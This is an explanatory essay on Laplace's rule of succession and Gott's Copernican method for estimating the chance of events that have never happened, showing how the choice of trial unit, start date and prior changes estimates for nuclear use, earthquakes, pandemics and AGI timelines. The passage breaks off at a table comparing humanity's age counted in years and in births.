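# How the choice of trial unit and start date changes probability estimates for events that have never happened

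## How can a probability be estimated for something that has never happened?

Forecasters often have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, such as the arrival of a machine that can do any job a person can do. They have no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, but they can use the length of time, or the number of occasions, in which the event could have happened and did not. Two formulas turn this information into a probability. One goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who worked on the problem from the 1770s, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the other in 1993. Both require the forecaster to decide beforehand what to count and when to start counting.

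A running example is whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon in war in the next ten years, before December 2036. The last such use was in August 1945, so the event has happened, but not in the 81 years since. When rumours of an American nuclear strike on an Iranian underground site circulated in November 2026, Cook (2026), in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like*, described it as an unlikely step that would be the first use since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The count of uses excludes those two bombings because, as Sevilla and Erdil (2022) point out in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, when a forecaster starts counting from an occurrence, that occurrence was bound to be in the record, and it shows only that such events are possible.

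### Why zero out of 81 is a poor estimate

A frequency of zero does not show that an event is impossible. The obvious estimate divides the number of occurrences by the number of occasions, which here gives 0/81, or zero. Three coin tosses that all land tails also give a frequency of zero for heads, though heads can still come up. *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, on the mathematics site Cut the Knot, likewise objects to reading a few failures as proof that success is impossible.

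Eighty-one years is a longer record, but it still does not reduce the estimated probability to zero. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists moments that came close to nuclear war, or that people in office thought did. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war was one in three. In 2022, US agencies estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. People made these guesses under pressure, and the guesses may have been far too high. Still, a clean record that includes such episodes looks at least partly like luck.

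The chance of an event per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet, is called the hazard. Suppose the hazard of nuclear use were the same every year. For four possible hazards, the table gives the chance of getting through 81 years without nuclear use, and the chance of at least one use in the ten years after that.

| Hazard per year | Chance of 81 clear years | Chance of use in the next ten years |
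|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 44% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 19% | 18% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 40% |

A hazard of 5% a year fits the record badly. Hazards of 1% and 0.1% both fit it quite well, but the probabilities they imply for the next decade differ almost tenfold. The record therefore rules out high hazards but not low ones. To get a single estimate, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each possible hazard before taking the record into account.

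### Laplace's rule of succession

A trial is an occasion on which the event could have happened. If, for now, each year since 1945 counts as one trial, then n = 81 trials have passed without the event. Let p be the unknown chance of the event on any single trial. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace wrote that when a probability is unknown "we may suppose it equal to any value from zero to unity", and he treated all those values as equally likely at the outset. The probabilities a forecaster holds before taking the record into account are called the prior, and Laplace's is a uniform prior.

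From there the derivation takes two steps. If p were known, the chance of n trials in a row without the event would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is how the middle column of the table came about. Since p is unknown, average that quantity over every p from 0 to 1:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

This can be seen without calculus. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) shows that a uniform prior on p amounts to assuming that every possible total of occurrences is equally likely. In n trials the event can occur anywhere from 0 to n times, so there are n + 1 possible totals, including zero.

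Now ask for the chance that the next trial will also pass without the event, given that the first n did. By the same formula, n + 1 clear trials in a row have probability 1/(n + 2). Divide by the probability of the n clear trials already seen, 1/(n + 1), and the answer is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that the event does happen on the next trial is whatever remains:

1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2)

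The rule of succession estimates the probability that an event will happen in the next trial as (S + 1)/(n + 2), where S is the number of times it has happened in n trials. For an event that has not happened in 81 years, this gives 1/83, or about 1.2%, for the coming year. Forecasters often remember the rule, as Sevilla and Erdil put it, as adding one virtual success and one virtual failure to the real ones, then taking the ordinary frequency.

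The 81 in the denominator comes from the record, while the 1 in the numerator is the virtual success, which comes entirely from the prior. With no data at all the rule gives 1/2, so a forecaster who had applied it at the end of 1945 would have given even odds of nuclear use in 1946. Eighty-one years without nuclear use have lowered that estimate a great deal. The uniform prior put 95% of its weight on hazards above 5% a year, and after the record only about 1.5% of the weight is still there. But the estimate falls only as fast as trials accumulate, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that the virtual success makes the rule too aggressive when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

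Zabell calls the appeal to equal likelihood the rule's Achilles' heel, and traces a long line of critics who showed that treating all possibilities as equal gives contradictory answers depending on how one lists them. The derivation also needs the trials to resemble repeated draws from one urn, with the same p each time and no draw affecting another. There is serious doubt that 1962 and 1995 were draws from the same urn. The formula follows from its assumptions, as the statistician R. A. Fisher observed, so an objection to a particular use of it must be an objection to one of those assumptions.

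### More than one trial ahead

The rule so far covers one year, but the question was about ten. The ten-year probability is one minus the chance that nuclear weapons go unused in all ten years. Adding 1.2% ten times would give 12%, which is slightly too high because it counts twice any future in which nuclear weapons are used in two different years.

The same division does the job. The chance of n + k clear trials is 1/(n + k + 1), and the chance of the first n is 1/(n + 1), so the chance that the next k trials all pass without the event is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). The chance of at least one occurrence in the next k trials is therefore

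k/(n + k + 1)

The formula gives the same result as applying the rule one trial at a time. Suppose two trials have passed without the event and the forecast covers the next two. The formula gives 2/(2 + 2 + 1) = 2/5. Step by step, the chance of the event on the third trial is 1/4, so the chance that it doesn't occur is 3/4. If it doesn't, the chance on the fourth trial is 1/5, so the chance that it doesn't occur then is 4/5. The chance of no event in either trial is therefore 3/4 × 4/5 = 3/5, which leaves 2/5 for at least one occurrence. Each trial without the event lowers the estimate for the next, here from 1/4 to 1/5.

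For nuclear use, n = 81 and k = 10 give 10/92, or 10.9%.

### The sunrise problem

The best-known and most mocked use of the rule is Laplace's estimate of the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. David Hume had written in 1739 that a person who called the sunrise only probable would seem ridiculous. Richard Price took up the example in an appendix to Thomas Bayes's posthumous essay on chance, imagining someone newly arrived in the world who watches the sun return day after day and has nothing else to go on. Laplace took recorded history to be five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, with a sunrise on every one, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. The event that has never happened is a missed sunrise, and the rule puts its chance tomorrow at 1/1,826,215.

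The multi-trial formula gives a less reassuring result. Over the next five thousand years, with k equal to n, the chance of at least one missed sunrise is almost exactly one half. No astronomer would accept that, and neither would Laplace. Right after the famous bet in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he writes that "this number is incomparably greater for him" who understands what governs days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can stop it. As Zabell argues, critics have usually quoted the bet without this sentence. Laplace was working out what repetition alone can support for an observer who knows nothing else, and Price had attached a similar warning about total ignorance of nature.

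The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan, Laplace's chief English advocate, concluded that the rule's probabilities are "merely minima", which other knowledge may raise. He was right about sunrises, because everything astronomers know makes a miss less likely than the rule suggests. His conclusion applies less neatly to the nuclear question. Knowledge of how deterrence works might lower the 10.9%, while the history of crises might raise it. The rule's estimate is therefore a starting point, and the true probability could be higher or lower.

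### Gott's Copernican method

Gott reached nearly the same result by different reasoning. In 1969, on holiday in Europe after graduating from Harvard, he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and wondered how long it would last. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls reasoning that there was nothing special about the date of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life is over and three quarters remain, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end of the middle half, its future is a third as long as its past. Gott told a friend there was a 50% chance that the Wall would stand for between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

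The published version, *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993), takes its name from Copernicus's removal of the Earth from the centre of the universe. It assumes that the observer occupies no special place, and in particular no special moment in the life of the thing observed. Gott now used the middle 95% of that life. At the start of that stretch, 1/40 of the life is over and 39/40 remains, and at the end the proportions are reversed. The future will therefore last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past, with 95% confidence.

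A forecaster usually wants something slightly different: the chance that the thing will end within a given time. Let T be its present age and let f be the fraction of its whole life that has already gone by. Gott's assumption is that f is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing ends within the next t years if its whole life is shorter than T + t, and that is so when f is greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is

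1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

The formula agrees with Gott's original figures for the Wall. With T = 8, the chance that the Wall ends within 24 years is 24/32, or three quarters, and the chance that it ends within two and two-thirds years is one quarter. The chance that it ends between those two times is therefore 50%, as Gott gave.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports a test of the 95% range on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day the *Nature* paper came out. Of the 312 cases decided by 2007, the range had been right in 295, or just under 95%. This is good evidence that the range is about as reliable as claimed for a mixed group, but it helps little with any single member of the group. For President Clinton, 127 days into the job, the range ran from 3 to 4,953 days. Gott also tells readers not to use the method at a wedding to predict how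 long the marriage will last, because guests are there to see it begin. The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, concedes that the method has "a grain of truth" but denies that it works universally.

For the nuclear question, we observe a run of years without nuclear use that is now 81 years long. The 95% range for how much longer it will last is about 2 to 3,160 years, and the chance that it ends within ten years is 10/(81 + 10), or 11.0%.

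Laplace's formula gave 10.9%. Both formulas divide the length of the forecast by the length of the past plus the forecast, except that Laplace's adds 1 to the denominator. The extra 1 hardly matters on a long record, but with one clear year behind and one year ahead, Laplace's formula gives a third and Gott's gives a half. Sevilla and Erdil also reach Gott's formula, t/(T + t), starting from Laplace's rule, in what they call its time-invariant version.

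### What the forecaster has to supply

Both calculations needed inputs, and it helps to have names for them. The *clock* is the quantity in which the forecaster counts trials. Here it was calendar years, but it could be something else that piles up, such as hours of research or uses of a system. The *start date* is the date from which the forecaster counts trials without the event, here August 1945. The *horizon* is the future period the forecast covers, here ten years. *Exposure* is the amount of the clock's quantity that accumulates between two dates. Past exposure, E_now, is 81 years, and exposure by the end of the forecast period, E_then, is 91. In these terms Gott's formula becomes

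(E_then − E_now)/E_then

which is the share of all exposure, past and future, that still lies ahead. Laplace's formula is the same with 1 added to the denominator, so long as each trial is one unit of the clock.

The question specifies the horizon, but the forecaster has to choose the trial unit and the start date, and the number 81 depended on both. A forecaster who thinks that nuclear danger arises mainly in confrontations between nuclear-armed states might count crises instead of years, beginning with the ones on Bunn's list. Another, who thinks that nuclear war in the relevant sense requires two nuclear powers, might start in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Both choices are defensible, and each changes the denominator. Neither formula defines a trial or a start date, so the forecaster can apply either formula with any of these choices.

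## Does it matter whether the record is cut into years, months or days?

The 81 years since 1945 are also 972 months, or roughly 29,600 days. A forecaster who uses calendar time as the clock still has to choose how long one trial lasts. Changing the trial length while keeping the same clock is called re-slicing. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report on when artificial general intelligence (AGI, software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person) might arrive, counts a change as re-slicing if the ratio between the numbers of trials in any two periods stays the same. Going from years to months meets this test because it multiplies past and future trials alike by twelve. The forecast should stay the same, since nothing about the world has changed, but under Laplace's rule it changes.

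Sevilla and Erdil show this with an invented region whose seismograph has recorded ten years without an earthquake. The region's architects want to know the chance that the next ten years will be quiet too. Ada, the chief seismologist, treats the decade as one trial. One trial has passed without an earthquake, so the chance of an earthquake in the next is 1/3 and the chance of another quiet decade is 2/3. Her assistant Byron counts ten yearly trials and multiplies the chances of ten more quiet years:

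11/12 × 12/13 × … × 19/20 × 20/21 = 11/21

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 11/21, or 52%. Ada and Byron have read the same seismograph. Had they cut the decade into N pieces, the chance of another quiet decade would have been

(N + 1)/(2N + 1)

which is 2/3 for N = 1 and falls towards 1/2 as N grows. With monthly trials it is 121/241, or 50.2%.

### One word, two priors

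Ada and Byron both start from a uniform prior, but Ada's is over the chance of an earthquake per decade and Byron's is over the chance per year, so they start with different beliefs. Before looking at the seismograph, Ada puts the chance of a quiet decade at 1/2. Byron puts it at 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, and a colleague with a uniform prior over the chance per month would put it at 1/121.

A decade is more likely than not to pass without an earthquake only if the yearly chance of one is below 6.7%. Ada gives a 50% probability that the yearly chance is that low. Byron, who treats all yearly chances from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives a probability of 6.7%. They disagree this much before either has any evidence. The old objection to treating possibilities as equally likely applies here, because how one lists them depends on the length of a trial.

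In a reply to a reader of the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson traced the problem to Laplace's rule assigning a 50% chance of success to the first trial, however long the trial is. The rule would give an earthquake a 50% chance of happening within a day if the first trial is a day, and within thirty years if it is thirty years, but these estimates can't both describe the same ignorance.

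### How large the effect can get

Let T be the length of the record, t the horizon and u the length of one trial, all in years. The record then holds T/u trials and the horizon t/u. Put these into Laplace's formula for several trials, k/(n + k + 1), multiply top and bottom by u, and the chance of at least one occurrence is

t/(T + t + u)

The trial length, u years, affects the formula only by adding u to the denominator, as if the record contained one more trial without the event. Ada's estimate of an earthquake is 10/(10 + 10 + 10) and Byron's is 10/(10 + 10 + 1). The table applies the formula to ten-year forecasts of the earthquake, nuclear use after 81 years without it, and AGI as someone might have forecast it when the field of AI began, with no record.

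| Length of one trial | Earthquake, 10 quiet years | Nuclear use, 81 clear years | AGI, no record yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 33% | 9.9% | 50% |
| Two years | 45% | 10.8% | 83% |
| One year | 48% | 10.9% | 91% |
| One month | 49.8% | 11.0% | 99% |
| Ever shorter | 50% | 11.0% | 100% |

In the nuclear column the choice hardly matters. As trials get shorter, the estimate rises toward t/(T + t), which is 1 + u/(T + t) times the estimate with trials of length u. A trial can be no longer than the horizon, because the forecast must cover at least one whole trial. So if the record is at least as long as the horizon, u is at most half of T + t, and shorter trials can raise the estimate by a factor of at most 1.5. Ada's case, with one trial in the record and one in the horizon, reaches that maximum, since her estimate can rise from 1/3 to 1/2. Davidson's working rule is that the effect becomes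 negligible once there are more than about five trials in the record and five in the horizon. With six of each, shorter trials can raise the estimate by at most about 8%.

The AGI column has no record to limit the effect of trial length. Its 83%, 91% and 99% are Davidson's own examples, and they differ more than they appear to. The chance of still having no AGI after ten years is 17% with two-year trials, 9% with yearly ones and under 1% with monthly ones, a twentyfold spread from trial length alone. Davidson's larger complaint against the rule is that all three forecasts were far too confident.

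In the nuclear column, the forecaster who counts days and the one who counts years agree on 11% for the next decade because the record now outweighs both priors. As Davidson pointed out in the same forum reply, the choice of trial unit stops mattering only after so much time has passed that, under the rule, the event should have happened long ago. Yearly trials gave 81 years without the event a probability of 1 in 82, and daily trials gave it about 1 in 29,600, so the daily prior was further off.

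### A rule with no slices

Sevilla and Erdil propose replacing discrete trials with continuous time, so that the event can happen at any moment. They model occurrences as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per year, so the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt). The forecaster doesn't know λ and needs a prior for it.

Suppose the forecaster knows only that λ is a rate and greater than zero. Someone who measures rates per month is then in exactly the same position as someone who measures them per year, and the two should write down the same function f for their prior. Changing the unit multiplies every rate by some constant c, and the two priors agree only if

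c · f(cλ) = f(λ)

for every c. Setting λ = 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, so f(λ) must be proportional to 1/λ. This is the scale-invariant prior. It gives the same weight to every tenfold band of rates: between once a year and once a decade, between once a decade and once a century, and so on without end in both directions. Because the bands never run out, the total weight is infinite, and statisticians call such a prior improper. An improper prior can still be useful, provided the evidence cuts the weight down to a finite total.

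After S occurrences in T years, the weight on each rate is proportional to λ^S · e^(−λT)/λ. If the event has happened at least once, the total is finite, and the chance of t more years without it works out as

(T/(T + t))^S

With one earthquake in ten years, the chance of a quiet decade is 1/2, whatever unit of time the seismologists use.

With no occurrences the method breaks down. The formula becomes (T/(T + t))^0, which equals 1, as though the event were certain never to happen. The quiet years are strong evidence against high rates but almost no evidence against rates near zero, where the weight remains infinite. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys set out the 1/λ prior in his *Theory of Probability* (1939), and *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008) notes the book's difficulties in handling improper priors. *Statistics with improper posteriors*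 (2018) defends the leftover weights, e^(−λT)/λ, as a correct record of what the forecaster has learned, since they differ from the prior and later evidence can update them consistently. That is fair, but the weights still don't give a probability for the next ten years.

One solution is for the forecaster to set a minimum rate, but the estimate then depends on the minimum chosen. After ten years without an earthquake, the chance of one in the next ten is 17% if the minimum is once in a thousand years, 6% if it is once in a million years, and 4% if it is once in a billion.

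Sevilla and Erdil choose instead to add one virtual success, as Laplace's rule does. An extra occurrence multiplies the weights by λ, which cancels the 1/λ and leaves e^(−λT). That has a finite total, and the chance of the event in the next t years becomes

t/(T + t)

This is the time-invariant rule for an event that has never happened, identical to Gott's formula. For the seismologists it gives 50%.

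The virtual success is a strong assumption. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* derives the same weights, e^(−λ) for one unit of observation, from a flat prior on the rate and zero observed events. Adding a virtual success to the scale-invariant prior is therefore equivalent to replacing it with a flat prior, which gives each tenfold band of rates ten times the weight of the band below. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that this makes low rates artificially unlikely.

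Adding half a virtual success instead of one makes the chance of the event 1 − √(T/(T + t)). This doesn't depend on how the record is sliced either, so wanting an estimate with that property doesn't settle how much to add. Davidson treats the number of virtual successes as an input to choose, and notes that another standard prior named after Jeffreys corresponds to exactly one half. With that prior, the seismologists' 50% would be 29%, and the 11.0% for nuclear use would be 5.7%. Halving the virtual success moves the nuclear estimate far more than any choice among decades, years and days.

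### Other routes to the same formula

The case for one whole virtual success rests partly on the fact that several other arguments end at t/(T + t). Eric Neyman suggested to Sevilla and Erdil that they keep Laplace's rule and cut time ever more finely. With the record in N pieces, the chance of t more clear years is

(N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1)

As N grows, the two 1s stop mattering and the fraction approaches T/(T + t), so the forecaster no longer has to pick a unit. The limit still includes Laplace's virtual success, because a uniform prior on the chance per slice becomes a flat prior on the rate as the slices shrink. Neyman's limit is a tidier way to reach the flat prior, but it gives no new reason to believe it.

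Solomonoff induction is a better candidate for independent support of the time-invariant rule. It is a theory of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. Sevilla and Erdil use a stripped-down version in which every program prints some number k of zeros, standing for moments without the event, and then ones forever. The programs differ only in k. Writing k in binary so that the computer can tell where the number ends takes about twice as many digits as k alone, and each digit halves the weight, so a program with k zeros gets a weight of about 1/k². After N zeros, the chance of at least fN more is then 1/(1 + f), which is the time-invariant rule. The argument assumes that a one will eventually appear. If the forecaster also includes the program that prints zeros forever, that program's share of the weight grows as the zeros accumulate, and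 Sevilla and Erdil concede that nothing in their continuous-time setting fixes its initial weight.

Gott's reasoning produces the same weights. Suppose that before seeing the Berlin Wall, a forecaster gives each possible lifetime L a weight of 1/L and assumes, as Gott did, that the visit was equally likely to happen at any moment of the Wall's life. The chance of catching a wall of lifetime L at exactly age eight is also proportional to 1/L. Multiplying these gives 1/L², and the rest of the calculation is the same as before. Sevilla and Erdil remark that assuming an extra success has the same effect as assuming an observer who might have looked at any time. Caves objects that Gott's rule needs this particular prior on lifetimes and does not follow just from assuming that the visit came at no special moment.

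*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* calls the prior unreasonable for any ordinary phenomenon. Gott had proposed an upper limit of 10^5,000,000 years to keep the total finite. With that limit, even if the range began at one year, the prior chance that the Wall would last between one and a thousand years would be less than one in a million, which nobody believed. This damages Gott's forecast less than it suggests, because a wall that was going to stand for 10^1,000 years would almost never be observed at the age of eight, so learning the Wall's age nearly rules out the absurd lifetimes. It is still open to dispute whether a lifetime between 10 and 100 years was as likely, beforehand, as one between 100 and 1,000.

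### Short records, and events that have happened

The time-invariant rule removes the need to choose a trial unit, but it makes forecasts near the start date worse. As the record length T shrinks towards zero, t/(T + t) approaches 1 for any horizon t. One month into the history of AI research, the rule would have given a 99.2% chance of AGI within ten years, the same figure that Laplace's rule gives at the outset with monthly trials. Sevilla and Erdil advise against using the rule when the record is much shorter than the horizon. They also recommend using background knowledge where there is any, for instance by choosing the chance of success on the first trial directly, as Davidson does.

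Once the event has happened several times, the size of the slices matters less, and soon the prior does too. The blog post *Laws of Succession*, on Entropic Thoughts, estimates the chance of a week without heads for a coin that has come up heads four times in a year of tosses. The estimate is 90.7% with weekly tosses, 90.8% with daily tosses and 90.9% with tosses every minute. The post advises that the plain Laplace rule with small enough slices will do in practice, which is also true for a long record without the event.

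In Sevilla and Erdil's figures for large earthquakes in Chile, the prior's influence fades more slowly. From the three most recent quakes of magnitude 8 or more, the scale-invariant prior gave a 38% chance of no such quake in the following seven and a half years, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 24%. Nearly all of that gap comes from the virtual success that Laplace's rule adds, which the scale-invariant calculation does not need when there are real occurrences to count. With fourteen quakes going back to 1906, the estimates were 44% and 40%.

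### Choosing a natural unit

Jonas Moss takes the opposite course and keeps the slices. In Sevilla and Erdil's account, the forecaster decides which unit is the natural one for the event, puts the uniform prior on that unit only, and converts it for every other. Suppose the natural unit is a day. If the chance of a quiet day is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of a quiet hour is the 24th root of that number, since 24 quiet hours make a quiet day. Such a root leans heavily towards 1. Its distribution is the one statisticians write as Beta(24, 1), and a forecaster can treat it as 24 virtual quiet hours and one virtual event. (Sevilla and Erdil's summary prints the ratio of units the other way up, which would make quiet hours rare.)

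After d quiet days, the forecaster who counts hours has 24d real quiet hours and 24 virtual ones. The chance of another j quiet days is

(24d + 24)/(24d + 24 + 24j) = (d + 1)/(d + 1 + j)

which is what Laplace's rule gives in days. Ada and Byron would never have disagreed if they had first agreed on a natural unit and converted from it.

They would have had to agree on one, though, and choosing a unit means giving even odds that the event happens within the first such unit. The formula t/(T + t + u) still holds, with u now the natural unit, but u can be much longer than the horizon, in which case the factor of 1.5 no longer applies. A forecaster who thinks nuclear use has a natural unit of a thousand years gets 10/(81 + 10 + 1,000), or 0.9%, for the next decade, against 11% for one who uses a unit of one year. Sevilla and Erdil call the approach reasonable but prefer a mechanical rule that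 doesn't require the forecaster to choose a unit. Some events have an obvious unit, such as a launch for rocket failures, but earthquakes don't.

### Is a pandemic one occurrence or twelve?

Cutting a record that contains no events into different units changes only the number of trials, because if no year contains the event, no month does either. A record that contains a long event is harder to count. Among the questions collected in *What should I ask Alan Hájek, philosopher of probability* (2022), Sevilla asked whether a global pandemic that fills one year out of twenty is one occurrence in 20 trials or 12 occurrences in 240.

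Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives (1 + 1)/(20 + 2), a 9% chance of a pandemic next year. With monthly trials, the same pandemic counts as twelve occurrences, and the chance of at least one pandemic month next year is 48%. Switching between years, months and days changed the nuclear estimate far less. The monthly pandemic figure is wrong because the rule treats each month as a separate draw, when the first pandemic month made the next eleven close to inevitable.

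Longer trials cause the opposite error, because they can count several events as one. Chile's three quakes came in February 2010, April 2014 and September 2015, so a forecaster who counted decades from 2010 would have recorded one occurrence. Sevilla and Erdil note that short enough trials separate events like these, but only because an earthquake is over in minutes.

Counting beginnings avoids both mistakes. One pandemic began in the 240 months, so the monthly rule gives a 9.3% chance that a new one will start next year, close to the yearly rule's 9.1%. If a second pandemic could not have begun during the first, the first one's twelve months were not trials, and leaving them out raises the figure to 9.7%. If a pandemic is already under way, the chance that one will begin next year is very different from the chance that there will be one next year, so the forecaster has to check which of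 the two the question is about.

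## What changes when trials are counted in something other than time?

Switching from years to months multiplies past and future trials by the same number, but switching to births, flights or dollars spent usually does not, because their yearly totals can vary widely. Such a switch can drastically change the forecast, even with a long record.

The time-invariant rule carries over to any clock. Its derivation assumed that the event occurs at a constant rate λ per year and that the forecaster's starting weights on λ are flat, and it used no other fact about years. Let λ be the rate per unit of some other quantity. The chance of getting through an exposure of E units without the event is e^(−λE). After an exposure of E_now without it, the weight on each λ is proportional to e^(−λE_now), so the chance that the event has still not happened when exposure reaches E_then is

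∫₀^∞ e^(−λE_then) dλ ÷ ∫₀^∞ e^(−λE_now) dλ = (1/E_then) ÷ (1/E_now) = E_now/E_then

The chance of at least one occurrence by then is therefore

1 − E_now/E_then

The estimate depends only on the ratio of the two exposures, not on how many years the record covers. If total exposure will grow by a tenth during the forecast period, the estimate is 9.1%. If it will double, the estimate is 50%, and if it will grow tenfold, 90%.

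### Absolute units and doublings

Suppose people had used a new kind of machine 1,000 times when record-keeping began, and the cumulative total has quadrupled every year for the ten years since, reaching about a billion. None of the machines has ever caused a fatal fire, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that one will in the coming year, when the total should quadruple again.

The forecaster can count uses, which will rise from one billion to four billion in total by the end of next year. The chance of a fire next year is then 1 − 1/4, or 75%, because three quarters of all uses by the end of that year will have taken place during it.

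The forecaster can also count doublings of the total. A fourfold rise is two doublings, so the record contains 20 doublings and will contain 22 by the end of next year. The chance of a fire is 2/22, or 9.1%, the same as the 1/11 from counting calendar years.

Uses are an absolute unit because each one adds the same amount to the total. Doublings are a proportional unit because each one multiplies the total by two, so the twentieth doubling in the record added about 524,000 times as many uses as the first. Doublings and years agree here because the total has grown at a steady exponential pace, with exactly two doublings every year. They stop agreeing as soon as the pace changes. The table keeps the ten-year record fixed and varies the pace of growth next year.

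| Growth of the total next year | Counted in uses | Counted in doublings | Counted in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.7% | 9.1% |
| Twofold | 50% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Fourfold, as before | 75% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Sixteenfold | 94% | 17% | 9.1% |

Calendar years pass at the same rate whatever people do with the machine, so the last column never changes. Uses and years match in the top row only because of the numbers chosen. The choice between absolute and proportional units matters so much in AI forecasting because the computing power used to train AI models has multiplied from year to year.

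With the absolute count, the estimate for the next year stays close to 75% however long the record gets, as long as the total keeps quadrupling each year. Ten years without a fire are no more reassuring than three, because the most recent year always contains more trials than all the earlier years combined.

### Each clock implies a history of the hazard

None of these forecasters has made an arithmetical mistake. They disagree about how the danger of a fire has changed over the ten years.

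Let h(s) be the hazard per year at time s, which may rise and fall. The chance of no event between time 0 and time t is

e^(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds

H(t) is the total hazard accumulated by time t. If we measure time by H instead of the calendar, the chance of going from H = a to H = b without the event is e^(−(b − a)), which depends only on the difference b − a. The hazard is therefore constant, at one per unit of H. Actuaries call this kind of time scale *operational time*. It runs faster when the calendar-time hazard is higher.

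Suppose storms are three times as likely to cut a town's power in each of the six winter months as in each of the six summer months. A suitable clock advances one unit in each summer month and three in each winter month. If a new power line has just come through its first summer without a cut, a forecaster who counts months has six behind and six ahead, and puts the chance of a cut this winter at 50%. In the clock's units, past exposure is 6 and the winter will add 18, so the chance is 18/24, or 75%. The forecaster needs to know only the ratio between winter and summer risk, not how often storms cut the power, because the overall frequency is part of the unknown rate λ.

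A forecaster who chooses a trial unit assumes that the yearly hazard has always been proportional to the number of those units in the year. Counting years implies that the hazard of a fatal fire was the same in the first year of the record as in the tenth. Counting uses implies that it was 262,144 times as high in the tenth year as in the first, because there were 262,144 times as many uses. Counting doublings implies that the hazard depends on the growth rate of the total number of uses, not on the size of the total.

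If every use carries its own small risk of fire, counting uses is right. If fires come from a design flaw that appears only at some unknown scale of operation, counting doublings of use seems better, because the flaw could first appear at a million uses or at a trillion. The forecaster needs to know about the machines to judge which case applies.

### A clock for every answer

The freedom to choose a clock has no limit built into it. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance of the event to come out at q, where q is any number between 0 and 1. Any clock will do on which

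E_then = E_now/(1 − q)

Nuclear weapons were last used 81 years ago. A clock that runs in calendar years until December 2026 and then speeds up to read 810 by December 2036 gives a 90% probability that they will be used again in those ten years. A clock that instead slows down after December 2026, reading only 81.8 by December 2036, gives 1%. Both clocks change speed at the moment of the forecast, which looks contrived.

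Smoother clocks can do the same job. Let the clock read the number of years since 1945 raised to some power a. The estimate for the next ten years becomes

1 − (81/91)^a

With a = 1, the probability is the ordinary 11.0%. With a = 2, which means the yearly hazard has risen in proportion to the time since 1945, it is 20.8%. With a = 1/2, which means the hazard has been falling, it is 5.7%. Half a virtual success on the calendar clock also gave 5.7% because the two formulas are the same, so halving the virtual success is equivalent to adopting a clock that is slowing down. An a of about 0.09 gives 1%, and an a of about 20 gives 90%.

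An a of 20 is silly, since it makes nuclear war vastly more likely each decade than in the one before. But a historian has to base that objection on other evidence, because the record cannot rule the clock out. A record with no events has probability e^(−λE_now), and on any clock a low enough λ brings this as close to 1 as anyone likes. In the machine example, if λ is chosen on each clock so that the ten-year record had only a 1% chance of containing a fatal fire, every clock gives the clean record a probability of 99%. The chance of a fire next year is then 3% for the forecaster who counts uses and 0.1% for the one who counts years, and the ten-year record gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

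Because there were no fires, there are no dates to help show whether the risk was the same for each use or for each year. Events should be spread evenly, apart from chance, when trials are counted in the right unit. About 94% of all uses took place in the last two years of the record. With ten fires, about nine should have happened in those two years if the risk was the same for each use, but only about two if it was the same for each year.

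A clean record can count against a trial unit and a prior taken together, but not against the trial unit alone. One year into the record, a forecaster who applied the formula to uses would have put the chance of nine more years without a fire at about 1 in 262,000, while one who counted years would have put it at 1 in 10. The first forecast did badly because its flat prior on the rate per use gave very safe machines almost no probability when the record was short. Someone who also counted uses, but expected in advance no more than one fire in ten billion uses, would have found the decade without fires unremarkable.

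### Humanity's age in years and in births

In the most famous real case, Gott estimated how much longer the human species will last. He took humanity to be about 200,000 years old and multiplied that age by 1/39 and 39. This gave a 95% confidence estimate that the species will last at least another 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million.

In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the philosopher Bostrom argues that Gott's reasoning should use a "population clock" that counts human births instead of years. Because the population has grown, most of the people born so far have lived late in the history of the species. Someone who reasons as a randomly chosen human should therefore expect to live when the population is large, rather than treat every millennium as equally likely. Using 60 billion births to date, Bostrom gets a 95% range of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion births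 still to come.

Turning births into years requires a birth rate. Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* uses a higher estimate of 117 billion births so far, and about 130 million a year at present. At that pace the whole of human history would fit into 900 years. In present-day births, then, humanity is 900 years old, and applying Gott's factors to 900 gives a range of 23 to 35,100 years. (The 17,000 years of the title come from a one-sided version of the calculation, which puts the whole 5% of doubt on the far side.)

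| | Counted in years | Counted in births |
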